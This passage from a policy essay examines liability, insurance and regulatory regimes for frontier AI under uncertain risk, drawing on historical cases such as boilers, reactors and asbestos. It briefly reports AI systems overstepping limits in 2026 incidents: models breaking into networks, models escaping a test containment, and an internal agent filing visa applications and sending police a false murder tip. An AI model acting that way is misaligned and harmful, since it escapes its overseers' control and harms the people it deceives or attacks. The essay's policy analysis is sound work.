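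That last point, that insurers can make money, doesn't answer Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurance makes companies safer. It also applies poorly to frontier developers. A cyber insurer can misjudge thousands of clients and still get the average right, but an insurer with five clients has no useful average to rely on. The reply about refusing cover is stronger, because refusing requires only an inspection. It is uncertain whether a mutual would refuse one of its own members. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all, which gives the others a reason to be strict, but AI developers compete far more directly than electric utilities do.

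Trout states that his employer did not fund the paper. But compulsory insurance would expand the market for AI underwriting, even if the developers' mutual took the biggest policies.

### Public backstops

Some losses would be too large for any mutual. For these, Trout and colleagues look to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which created layered coverage for American nuclear accidents. Private insurers now cover about the first $500 million in damages from an accident. Nuclear operators collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government stands behind the rest. Because the private insurers' losses are capped, they can set a price without estimating the worst case. The operators' layer has needed even less advance pricing because operators pay most of it only after an accident.

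A similar scheme for AI would leave the government to pay for nearly all of an extreme loss. COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in health-related losses in the United States. If AI caused a pandemic of that size, private and industry layers as large as the nuclear ones would cover little more than 0.1% of the losses.

The government already carries much of that risk in practice, since it would have to respond to such a disaster with or without a scheme. Agreeing to terms beforehand would let it demand security measures and charge developers a premium. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of hacking or weapons abilities, which private testers can't produce. Without such terms, a government backstop can encourage carelessness. Trout and colleagues describe the federal terrorism insurance program created after 2001 as a straight subsidy, and cite evidence that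 it encouraged carelessness.

To set a premium for its own layer, however, the government needs the same probability that insurers could not estimate. For a possible loss of $1 trillion, the expected yearly cost is $1 billion if the annual chance is 1 in 1,000 and $10 million if it is 1 in 100,000. No test or insurance price can yet show which chance is closer to the truth.

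## How earlier regimes worked before their risks could be measured

Governments have had to control other dangerous technologies without a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster. In four of the five American cases below, they eventually replaced a question nobody could answer, such as how likely a boiler was to explode, with one that an inspector or engineer could answer. In the fifth, Congress required the regulator to answer the hard question before it could act, and the regime largely failed.

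### Steam boilers

American steamboats of the early 19th century ran on high-pressure boilers that sometimes exploded, and the crews didn't know why. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen, which then caught fire. After an explosion in 1830 killed about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory. But few people on the rivers read the results, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994).

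Congress passed its first law on steamboat boilers in 1838. Inspectors had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria, and their only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could rebut it, much as Ramakrishnan proposes to treat AI malfunctions. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no significant effect on explosions.

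A second law, passed in 1852, worked much better. The U.S. Congress required inspectors to test each high-pressure boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to 1.5 times the highest level they would allow in service. A new boiler of the standard size could run at 110 pounds per square inch if it withstood 165. This safety margin let inspectors approve or reject a boiler without estimating the chance of an explosion.

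Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the law. Multiplying their projected rates by the traffic gives about 131 explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860, compared with the actual 47. The law may not explain the whole difference, because better gauges, and pumps that kept feeding water to the boilers at the dock, spread at about the same time. Explosions per mile traveled had already fallen about fivefold between the late 1820s and the years around 1850. The basic engine design had settled by the end of the 1830s, so mechanics could keep making small improvements to it.

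The steamboat laws didn't cover factories, where insurers took the lead. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company insured boilers only if it could inspect them regularly. The company recounts that its founders had a simple theory that a boiler exploded when the pressure exceeded what it could bear. That theory was enough to justify looking for weak spots, even though nobody fully understood how metal fails.

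Voluntary insurance left many boilers uninspected. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that 170 exploded in 1880, killing 259 people. More than 2,000 exploded over the following decade, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The United States had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, so on average at least 1 in 500 exploded each year.

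Inspection also missed defects that inspectors could not see. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The boiler had passed an inspection the previous December. Thomson (2013), in *Learning from Ignorance*, notes that inspectors at the time could do little more than look, since the main techniques for finding hidden cracks came decades later.

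Massachusetts responded with strict design rules, and in 1915 ASME published a 114-page national code that set pressure limits, rivet spacing and relief valve capacity. Some manufacturers opposed it, but 49 states eventually wrote parts of the code into law, ASME reports. By about 1970 explosions had fallen almost to zero, even though power stations ran at roughly 16 times the pressure of 19th-century boilers. Better steel, welding and crack detection had contributed as much as the rules.

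Engineers still use margins to make up for missing information. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, ASME's code has required a safety factor of 5 for heating boilers but only 3 for nuclear components, because heating boilers go through fewer quality checks. When ASME later cut one of its margins from 4 to 3.5, Indiana refused to let owners use the change to justify higher pressures or thinner walls in existing vessels.

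### Nuclear reactors

Reactor engineers couldn't learn from frequent explosions, because there were none. The first substitute for a probability was distance. In the late 1940s an advisory committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping people away from a reactor by

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

An early rule for siting reactors required an exclusion zone extending 5 miles from a weapons reactor of 250,000 kilowatts. A large modern reactor, which produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, would need 17 miles. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) explains that the rule soon proved unworkable even at the remote Hanford site in Washington state, where the zones extended past the site's boundary.

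Reactor licensing came to depend on the "maximum credible accident", which engineers now call a design-basis accident. The designer listed serious events that experts considered credible, such as a large break in a cooling pipe, and showed that the plant could withstand each one under pessimistic assumptions. A meteor strike was possible but not "credible", so the designer could ignore it. Nobody had to calculate a probability, but the experts still had to judge which events were too unlikely to matter.

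In 1957 a government study known as WASH-740 estimated that if a reactor's cooling, backup cooling and containment building all failed, up to 3,400 people could die and property damage could reach $7 billion. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed reactors, asked experts how likely this was. Some refused to give a number because they thought nobody could know it. The other experts' answers suggested about one in a million per reactor-year, and the AEC continued to license reactors.

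In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) again estimated the harm from a worst-case reactor accident. Reactors had grown, and the estimate rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts to estimate the probability of such an accident. One concluded only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. The other put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC withheld the update until 1973.

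Larger reactors also undermined the margin that licensing relied on most. In 1966 experts realized that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment building. Until then, the AEC could argue that the building would hold no matter what happened inside it. Now safety depended on how reliably the emergency cooling and shutdown systems worked, which was disputed. General Electric put the chance of one type of shutdown failure at about 1 in 400 trillion, while AEC staff put it at 1 in 1,000. The staff's informal target for a major accident was one in a million per reactor-year. By the 3/n bound, confirming that target would have taken 3 million reactor-years without a major accident.

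The first full estimate of the probability of reactor accidents, WASH-1400, came out in 1975, when more than 50 American reactors were already running. Nearly 60 experts calculated it from the probabilities of component failures. In their 1974 draft, they estimated the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, almost 60 times the figure that regulators had assumed. The main dangers were small leaks, operator errors and single causes that disabled several systems at once. Licensing had concentrated on huge pipe breaks, which turned out to matter less, so reactors had real safety margins, but many of them protected against less important failures.

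In 1978 a review panel concluded that WASH-1400 had used valuable methods but understated its uncertainty. The study had examined only two reactors, and its summary compared rough accident estimates with well-measured risks such as plane crashes. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as major risks, and the NRC credits the accident with saving the study's reputation.

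The old rules had offered some protection, since the accident exposed nobody outside the plant to a significant dose of radiation. The NRC kept them, and its 1995 policy was to use probability estimates to complement them, according to *The evolution of the U.S. nuclear regulatory process*. Identifying a risk didn't guarantee quick action. WASH-1400 had listed a total loss of electric power as an important risk, but the NRC didn't adopt a rule on it until 1988.

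### Water pollution

Pollution in American rivers was easy to see in the 1960s, but it was hard to prove who had caused it. Under a 1965 law, states set standards for how clean each stretch of water should be. To act against a factory, officials had to show that its waste was making the river fail the standard. If 20 factories and three towns released waste into the same river, each could blame the others. A Senate committee found in 1971 that only one federal enforcement case had reached the courts in more than two decades.

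The Clean Water Act of 1972 made most of that proof unnecessary. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studied the treatment methods available to each industry and limited discharges to what a plant using those methods could achieve. Industry had to match the "best practicable" technology by 1977 and the stricter "best available technology economically achievable" by 1983. A plant could use any method that met the limit. For city sewage works, the EPA set a monthly average of 30 milligrams per liter for waste that uses up oxygen in the water. An inspector could check compliance by sampling at the pipe, without having to show that the discharge had killed any fish.

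Technology-based standards like these can require spending that does little good. Paper mills on the Pacific coast argued that the ocean would dilute their waste harmlessly, but in 1978 a federal appeals court held that the EPA didn't have to relax its limits for that reason. The standards can also be too weak, since several plants that each meet their limits can together overwhelm a small river. The Act therefore kept the old water quality standards as a backup, which brought back some of the difficulty of deciding which polluters had to cut more.

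Good evidence on the results of the Clean Water Act took decades to arrive. Keiser and Shapiro (2019), in *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, used 50 million pollution readings and found that the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. Federal grants for sewage works caused some of the improvement and cost about $1.5 million a year for each mile of river made fishable. The grants raised the total value of nearby houses by less than they cost, though house prices may miss some of the benefits. Nobody has clearly shown that the grants, which were a large part of the spending, were worth their cost.

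### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert genes from one organism into another. Some feared that the common gut bacterium *E. coli* could carry cancer genes or toxins out of a laboratory and into people. They could not estimate the risk from past accidents because there had been none. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health replaced the pause with containment rules.

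The rules sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be and banned a few outright. The rest required one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed laboratories (P4). Many also required a weakened host. For one class of host, no more than one cell in 100 million could survive outside special laboratory conditions. Researchers could check this limit by counting surviving bacteria, although they couldn't measure the chance of an epidemic.

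Containment also let scientists collect evidence safely. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it received. NIH scientists then tested a worst case inside a P4 laboratory. They put all the genes of a mouse virus into the bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments with that strain needed only minimal precautions.

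The rules delayed some scientists. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene went to a British military laboratory to get the containment it needed, but because of contamination it came back with rat DNA instead. The start-up Genentech succeeded first by using chemically made DNA, which was exempt from the strictest rules. The field as a whole was delayed only briefly, partly because the rules were easy to change. They applied only to institutions with NIH funding, though many companies followed them voluntarily.

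### Asbestos and the burden of proof

The dangers of asbestos were much better understood, because decades of research had shown that it causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. But under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA could ban a chemical only if the agency showed that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and if no less burdensome measure would reduce that risk enough.

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned nearly all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted later deaths. The estimated cost was $450 million to $800 million, or between $2.2 million and $5.4 million per life saved.

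In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges, who didn't dispute that asbestos is dangerous, objected that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and hadn't shown that each milder option, such as warning labels or workplace controls, would fail. They also wanted more evidence on the substitutes, some of which might be harmful too. For a few products the ban did look like poor value, since banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would have cost more than $200 million to save about seven lives.

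The court's objection was reasonable for those products, but its reading made the law almost unusable. To ban a chemical with many uses, the EPA would have to estimate the risk of every use under every alternative rule. It didn't complete another ban on an existing chemical under that part of the Act until after Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In 2024, the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still used commercially in the United States.

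The Act also made it hard for the EPA to get missing evidence. The agency generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that people would be heavily exposed to it, before it could order a company to run tests. Companies had to notify the EPA about new chemicals but didn't have to test them first, and a company that ran no tests made the agency's job harder. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data.

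Asbestos use fell by more than 90% between 1973 and 1991, partly because manufacturers faced enormous damage claims. Liability could work because mesothelioma, one of the diseases asbestos causes, has few other causes. Most AI harms can't be linked so clearly to a single cause.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Four conditions helped these regimes, though no case had all of them.

| Case | Stable designs | Visible failures | Few operators | Time to learn |
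|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Yes, on the rivers by the late 1830s | Yes | No | More than a century, with thousands of deaths |
| Reactors | Partly, because size grew quickly | Rarely | Yes | 18 years from WASH-740 to WASH-1400 |
| Water pollution | Mostly | At the pipe, but not once wastes mixed | No | 11 years to the stricter deadline |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, for the standard strain | None occurred, so experiments had to supply evidence | Hundreds of laboratories, many with NIH funding | About 3 years to the first relaxation |
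| Asbestos | Yes | Decades after exposure | No | 10 years to write one rule |
| AI in 2026 | No | Some are obvious and others go unnoticed | Yes at the frontier, no once weights are public | Months between major models |

Boiler inspection transfers least well to AI. A boiler that withstands 165 pounds of pressure today will probably withstand 110 tomorrow, but testers don't know how to overload a model in a way that gives the same assurance. On AISI's cyber range, results kept improving with larger token budgets, so the testers had found no upper limit from which to measure a safety margin. A boiler explosion is also impossible to miss, while Anthropic took more than three months to notice the first break-ins by its models. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that liability has a similar problem because it assumes fairly stable technologies and traceable causes. This criticism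 is too strong for incidents with complete logs, but it fits most others.

Even where failures are visible, learning from them is acceptable only if each one is small enough. A boiler explosion usually killed a few people, and society put up with thousands of explosions while engineers improved the designs. Regulators could learn this way from cases where chatbots give bad medical advice, but not from engineered pandemics, because the first one might kill millions.

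Reactors are a closer match for frontier AI because there are few operators, so one body could realistically inspect them all. Such a body can also have a lot of influence. The nuclear industry's own institute once brought about the firing of a utility's top two executives by telling the company's board and the NRC about warnings the two had ignored (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*).

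But reactor licensing also shows that a safety rule can become inadequate as a technology grows. Containment buildings seemed sufficient until reactors got bigger, and the largest AI training runs are growing quickly too. A list of credible accidents would be even less complete for a general-purpose model than it was for a reactor. The 2026 break-ins fit the pattern in WASH-1400, since a badly configured test network and weak monitoring resemble small leaks and operator errors much more than the dramatic scenarios in most safety policies.

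A technology-based standard for AI would require every developer to match the best current practice, for example in isolating tests or securing model weights. Inspectors could check this without estimating the risk, and the number of developers wouldn't matter much. But the best practice may be poor, as the low scores of developers' safety policies on risk analysis suggest. Nobody can yet measure how much catastrophic risk a developer's safeguards remove, either, whereas the EPA could measure how much pollution a treatment plant removed.

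Containment suits AI while developers are testing it. As in the DNA experiments, researchers can study a dangerous ability inside a sealed environment and relax the rules if the results are reassuring. But unlike the bacteria, AI models can search for a way out, and OpenAI's models found one in July 2026. Evidence about AI also goes out of date sooner. The mouse experiments remained relevant because biologists kept using the same strain, while AISI's cyber results from April were out of date by December. And companies usually build models to release them to millions of users, which ends containment.

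AI regulators could also repeat the asbestos failure. The EU's proportionality principle already makes this more likely, although EU courts give regulators more room for precaution than the American court gave the EPA. A US law that made an agency prove unreasonable risk for each model, and rule out every milder measure, would demand more than the EPA could manage for asbestos after decades of medical research. Asbestos, unlike AI models, also stayed the same during the ten years the EPA took to prepare the ban.

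## Choosing rules that need less measurement

A legislator who has to act in late 2026 can't wait for tests that show how likely an AI catastrophe is, but some rules depend on such tests less than others. Each rule below removes the need for one measurement but still depends on another, and someone is worse off when that other measurement is wrong.

### Strict liability instead of negligence

Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide which precautions a careful developer would have taken. Developers also have to consider decisions that negligence courts seldom examine. Weil points out that if an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making in such a heavy car. He expects courts to be equally narrow about AI, checking whether a developer used established safety techniques but not whether it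 should have built that kind of model.

Strict liability for AI makers would probably require legislation. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, considers courts unlikely to impose it under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The wording of the statute also matters, because American product liability is "strict" in name but has drifted toward negligence, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Someone who blames a faulty design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which for AI could mean comparing two versions of a model.

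The court still has to establish causation and damages, and the legislator has to decide whom the rule covers. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would cover a developer only if it had used more than 10^26 operations in a training run. The harm would also have to be large enough, for example 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage within 12 months. Victims of a cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and met none of the other criteria would have to rely on existing law, as would victims of a catastrophe caused by a small developer's unusually capable model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That boundary would follow the danger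 more closely than a compute threshold, but somebody would have to test models for that capability.

Under strict liability, careful developers pay, by design, for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Errors about causation mostly hurt victims who can't show which model harmed them.

### The debate between Weil and Frazier

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that it is too early to rely on liability. Judges without technical expertise could shape the industry in ways they didn't intend. States may lack the staff to enforce their own laws, qualified auditors are scarce, and terms such as "unreasonable risk" have no settled meaning. Dozens of differing state laws would hurt small developers most because they can't afford large compliance teams. Frazier wants Congress to prevent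 this patchwork.

Weil thinks the disagreement about AI risk makes liability more useful, because a legislature can adopt it without first deciding who is right. He adds that strict liability has no compliance rules that could vary between states, so a developer would have the same incentive everywhere.

Frazier's objections are strongest against negligence and against statutes that rely on audits. Under strict liability, judges don't set a standard of care and nobody needs an auditor. States could still differ on which developers they cover and how victims prove causation, so Weil overstates how uniform state rules would be. But moving the decision to Congress doesn't solve the problem of expertise, because federal officials writing safety rules would need the same knowledge of the risk.

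Weil's argument has a different gap. The people who choose a developer's safeguards also disagree about the risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $3 billion loss that its developer could pay. A $10 million safeguard that removed the danger would save an expected $30 million. A developer that puts the chance at 0.1% expects to save only $3 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil answers a similar worry by proposing compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer would then have to estimate the risk, and somebody would have to measure the capabilities.

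### Harms too large for any firm to pay

Ordinary damages work poorly for the largest harms. Weil writes in the magazine Noema that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to keep it from being even larger. He proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe when they cause a smaller, related harm.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. The developer would pay that amount as punitive damages, or $20 million per victim. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula:

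award = N × (c / C) × (e / E)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. The plaintiff's own loss is c, and C is the total expected loss from harms small enough to compensate. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe: e is how much precautions against this injury also reduce the larger risk, and E is the average for all such injuries. If the two are equal, the example gives

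$2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million) × 1 = $20 million.

The jury can count the injuries but has to estimate N. If the experts put the chance of catastrophe between 0.02% and 2%, the total award could be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil suggests using one set of evaluations to estimate whether the system could cause each kind of catastrophe (its capability) and another to estimate whether it would (its propensity). For the largest harms, then, his proposal needs the measurements that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

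He replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen the system fail. But his method requires the jury to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it before deployment. The jury can use the failure to decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise its estimate of their probability, so it loses much of its advantage.

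The jury may also need the probability of the smaller accident. Weil suggests basing C on the harm the system actually did. But if the clinical trial had a 10% chance of going wrong, a $2 billion award means the developer expected to pay only $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. Correcting this would take a $20 billion award, which could itself be more than the company can pay.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that suitable related harms may be hard to find. The break-ins of 2026 support his objection. They were the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but existing tort law may not compensate victims of an intrusion that does no tangible damage, so courts might have no case in which to award punitive damages. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according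 to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill might fill that gap for cyberattacks, but the gap might remain for biological weapons, where the warning may be a failed attack that injures nobody.

Trout also expects juries' estimates to vary so much that companies may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if smaller harms are unlikely to come before a catastrophe, though he doesn't think this is likely. In comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he grants that companies might learn to prevent the smaller harms without reducing the larger risk. A legislator shouldn't rely on punitive damages as the main protection against catastrophe while N is a guess.

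### Shifting the burden of proof

If the burden of proof shifts to the developer, the victim or regulator doesn't have to measure something only the developer can see. In September 2026, US senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials would no longer have to show carelessness, but they would still need a standard for what counts as proof.

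The EU's new product liability rules let courts presume a defect if a company fails to disclose evidence. Taylor Wessing's *Product liability directive* notes that nobody knows yet whether a technical lapse will be enough to trigger the presumption or whether key information has to be missing.

As with licensing, shifting the burden of proof without better evidence only changes who loses the unclear cases, from deserving victims to careful developers. The shift is more useful if it leads developers to keep better records, which makes fewer cases unclear. A legislator should therefore shift the burden to developers on matters they can document, such as what their model did and which tests they ran, but not on whether the model could ever cause a catastrophe.

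### Flat fees and pooled contributions

A government that charges every developer by the same simple formula doesn't have to estimate each one's risk. American nuclear operators paid for government indemnity this way, at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power output. Trout points out that the fee could encourage operators to take care only in choosing how large a plant to build. An AI fee based on training compute would have the same weakness, because careless and careful developers would pay the same amount for training runs of the same size.

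The government also has to set the fee. Taxpayers cover the shortfall after a disaster if the fee is too low, while developers and their customers overpay if it is too high. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which respondents estimate the risk and predict what others will answer. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. This can reward people for honestly reporting what they know, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

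He also recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If the fee were proportional to effective compute, the fee for the same training run a year later could differ 20-fold depending on which estimate the government used.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes "shared residual liability", a pool in which each frontier developer would pay part of the cost of a competitor's catastrophe. Nobody would have to rank the developers by risk in advance, and each would have a reason to share safety tools with the others. Courts would still have to establish causation and damages, and careful developers would pay for losses caused by careless ones. If five developers split every loss equally, one that prevents a $100 million loss saves itself only $20 million,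 which weakens its incentive to prevent the loss. The responsible developer should therefore pay as much as it can before the others contribute.

### Liability caps

A cap on damages lets an insurer sell cover without estimating the worst possible loss. Legislators have to choose the cap, and victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cap for American nuclear accidents doesn't limit the actual risk of harm.

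A liability cap can increase the risk. Suppose a developer faces a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth $500 million a year to society, but with a $10 billion cap it saves the developer only $5 million a year in expected liability, so the developer doesn't buy it. Bankruptcy has the same effect on a company worth $10 billion, so a cap weakens incentives only if it is below what the company and its insurers could pay.

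Weil opposes liability caps for frontier AI because nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe. He argues that regulators could rely on strict engineering rules for nuclear reactors, but AI developers need a financial reason to look for safeguards that don't exist yet. A legislator who needs a cap to attract insurers should therefore cap the insurer's payment and leave the developer liable for the rest.

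### Mandatory disclosure

A disclosure rule needs no estimate of how dangerous a model is. Legislators have to define what developers must report, and developers have to notice when it happens. Noticing has proved difficult. OpenAI didn't realize it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach until nearly a week afterward, according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). In October, Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill out US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company told the governments involved months after the incidents, apparently because it had only just found them in its logs.

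The White House ordered frontier developers to disclose any known "rogue AI" incidents immediately. Because the rule covers only known incidents, a company can report fewer of them by not looking as hard, and the public bears the harm from those it misses. Requiring developers to keep logs and search them on a schedule would help, and an inspector could check that they did. Overreporting mainly takes up staff time, so legislators can define "incident" broadly.

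### Which rules produce measurements

Some of these rules could also improve the evidence that later rules depend on, but at very different speeds.

| Source | What it can show | When it becomes useful |
|---|---|---|
| Compute records | Who is training large models | Before training |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and how | Days after somebody notices |
| License files | Test results for every applicant, including models that never cause harm | At each application or renewal |
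| Insurance claims | How often losses happen and what they cost | After about a year for common losses, possibly decades for rare ones |
| Court discovery | What a company knew and decided | Usually a year or more after the harm |

Only the first three sources can keep up with models that change every few months. Lawsuits are especially slow. The teenager in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* died in February 2024, and the case took almost two years to settle. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. Any documents OpenAI has to produce may describe models it no longer sells, but they could still be valuable because a company's testing and supervision habits can outlast any one model. Some claims data also go out of date quickly. Last year's failure rate may be useless for a new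 agent, while the cost of a leaked customer file probably changes little.

Other rules hide evidence or fail to produce it. Negligence law gives companies a reason not to investigate dangers that would be expensive to fix. Strict liability weakens that reason, but plaintiffs also have less need to examine a company's decisions. Confidential settlements hide what lawyers found, and insurers that exclude AI losses collect no claims data on them. Flat fees produce almost no information about individual developers, and a compute threshold gives developers a reason to undercount their compute.

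Legislators can offset some of this by requiring incident reports and log retention regardless of the liability rule. If a developer destroys or fails to keep the required logs, courts could presume that its model caused the harm, provided that is plausible. This presumption would help victims without requiring anyone to estimate risk, and it would give developers a financial reason to keep the logs.

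The table rates each regime at three levels of measurement. With "weak" measurement, the situation in late 2026, tests can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one or estimate rare harms. With "moderate" measurement, tests could also reliably rank models by danger and predict common failures in real use. With "strong" measurement, they could estimate the probability of a catastrophe to within about a factor of ten.

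| Regime | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Works bluntly: catches missing cheap precautions | Works for common harms | Works if the developer can pay |
| Strict liability for harms a developer can pay | Works bluntly: victims without logs often lose | Works | Works |
| Punitive damages for uninsurable risk | Fails: juries guess the main input | Works bluntly: juries can compare models but not size the risk | Works if smaller related harms occur first |
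| Safe harbor based on a test | Fails, except for common failures that testers can reproduce | Works bluntly: unsafe for rare harms | Works |
| Licensing | Works bluntly: many mistaken decisions | Works bluntly: fewer unclear cases | Works |
| Compute threshold for reporting | Works bluntly | Works as a first filter | Works as a first filter |
| Hard cap on training compute | Works bluntly: the level is a guess | Works bluntly | Works bluntly: compute is still a crude proxy |
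| EU rebuttal and designation | Works bluntly: only for clear cases | Works | Works |
| Insurance for ordinary AI losses | Works bluntly: through limits and exclusions | Works | Works |
| Catastrophe insurance priced by developer | Fails: prices are mostly guesses | Works bluntly: riskier developers can pay more | Works up to the limit of insurers' capital |
| Flat or pooled contributions | Works bluntly: raises money but rewards care poorly | Works bluntly | Works if contributions follow each developer's risk |
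| Liability cap | Works bluntly: the public carries the excess | Works bluntly | Works if developers pay for the public's share |
| Mandatory disclosure | Works for incidents that developers notice | Works | Works |
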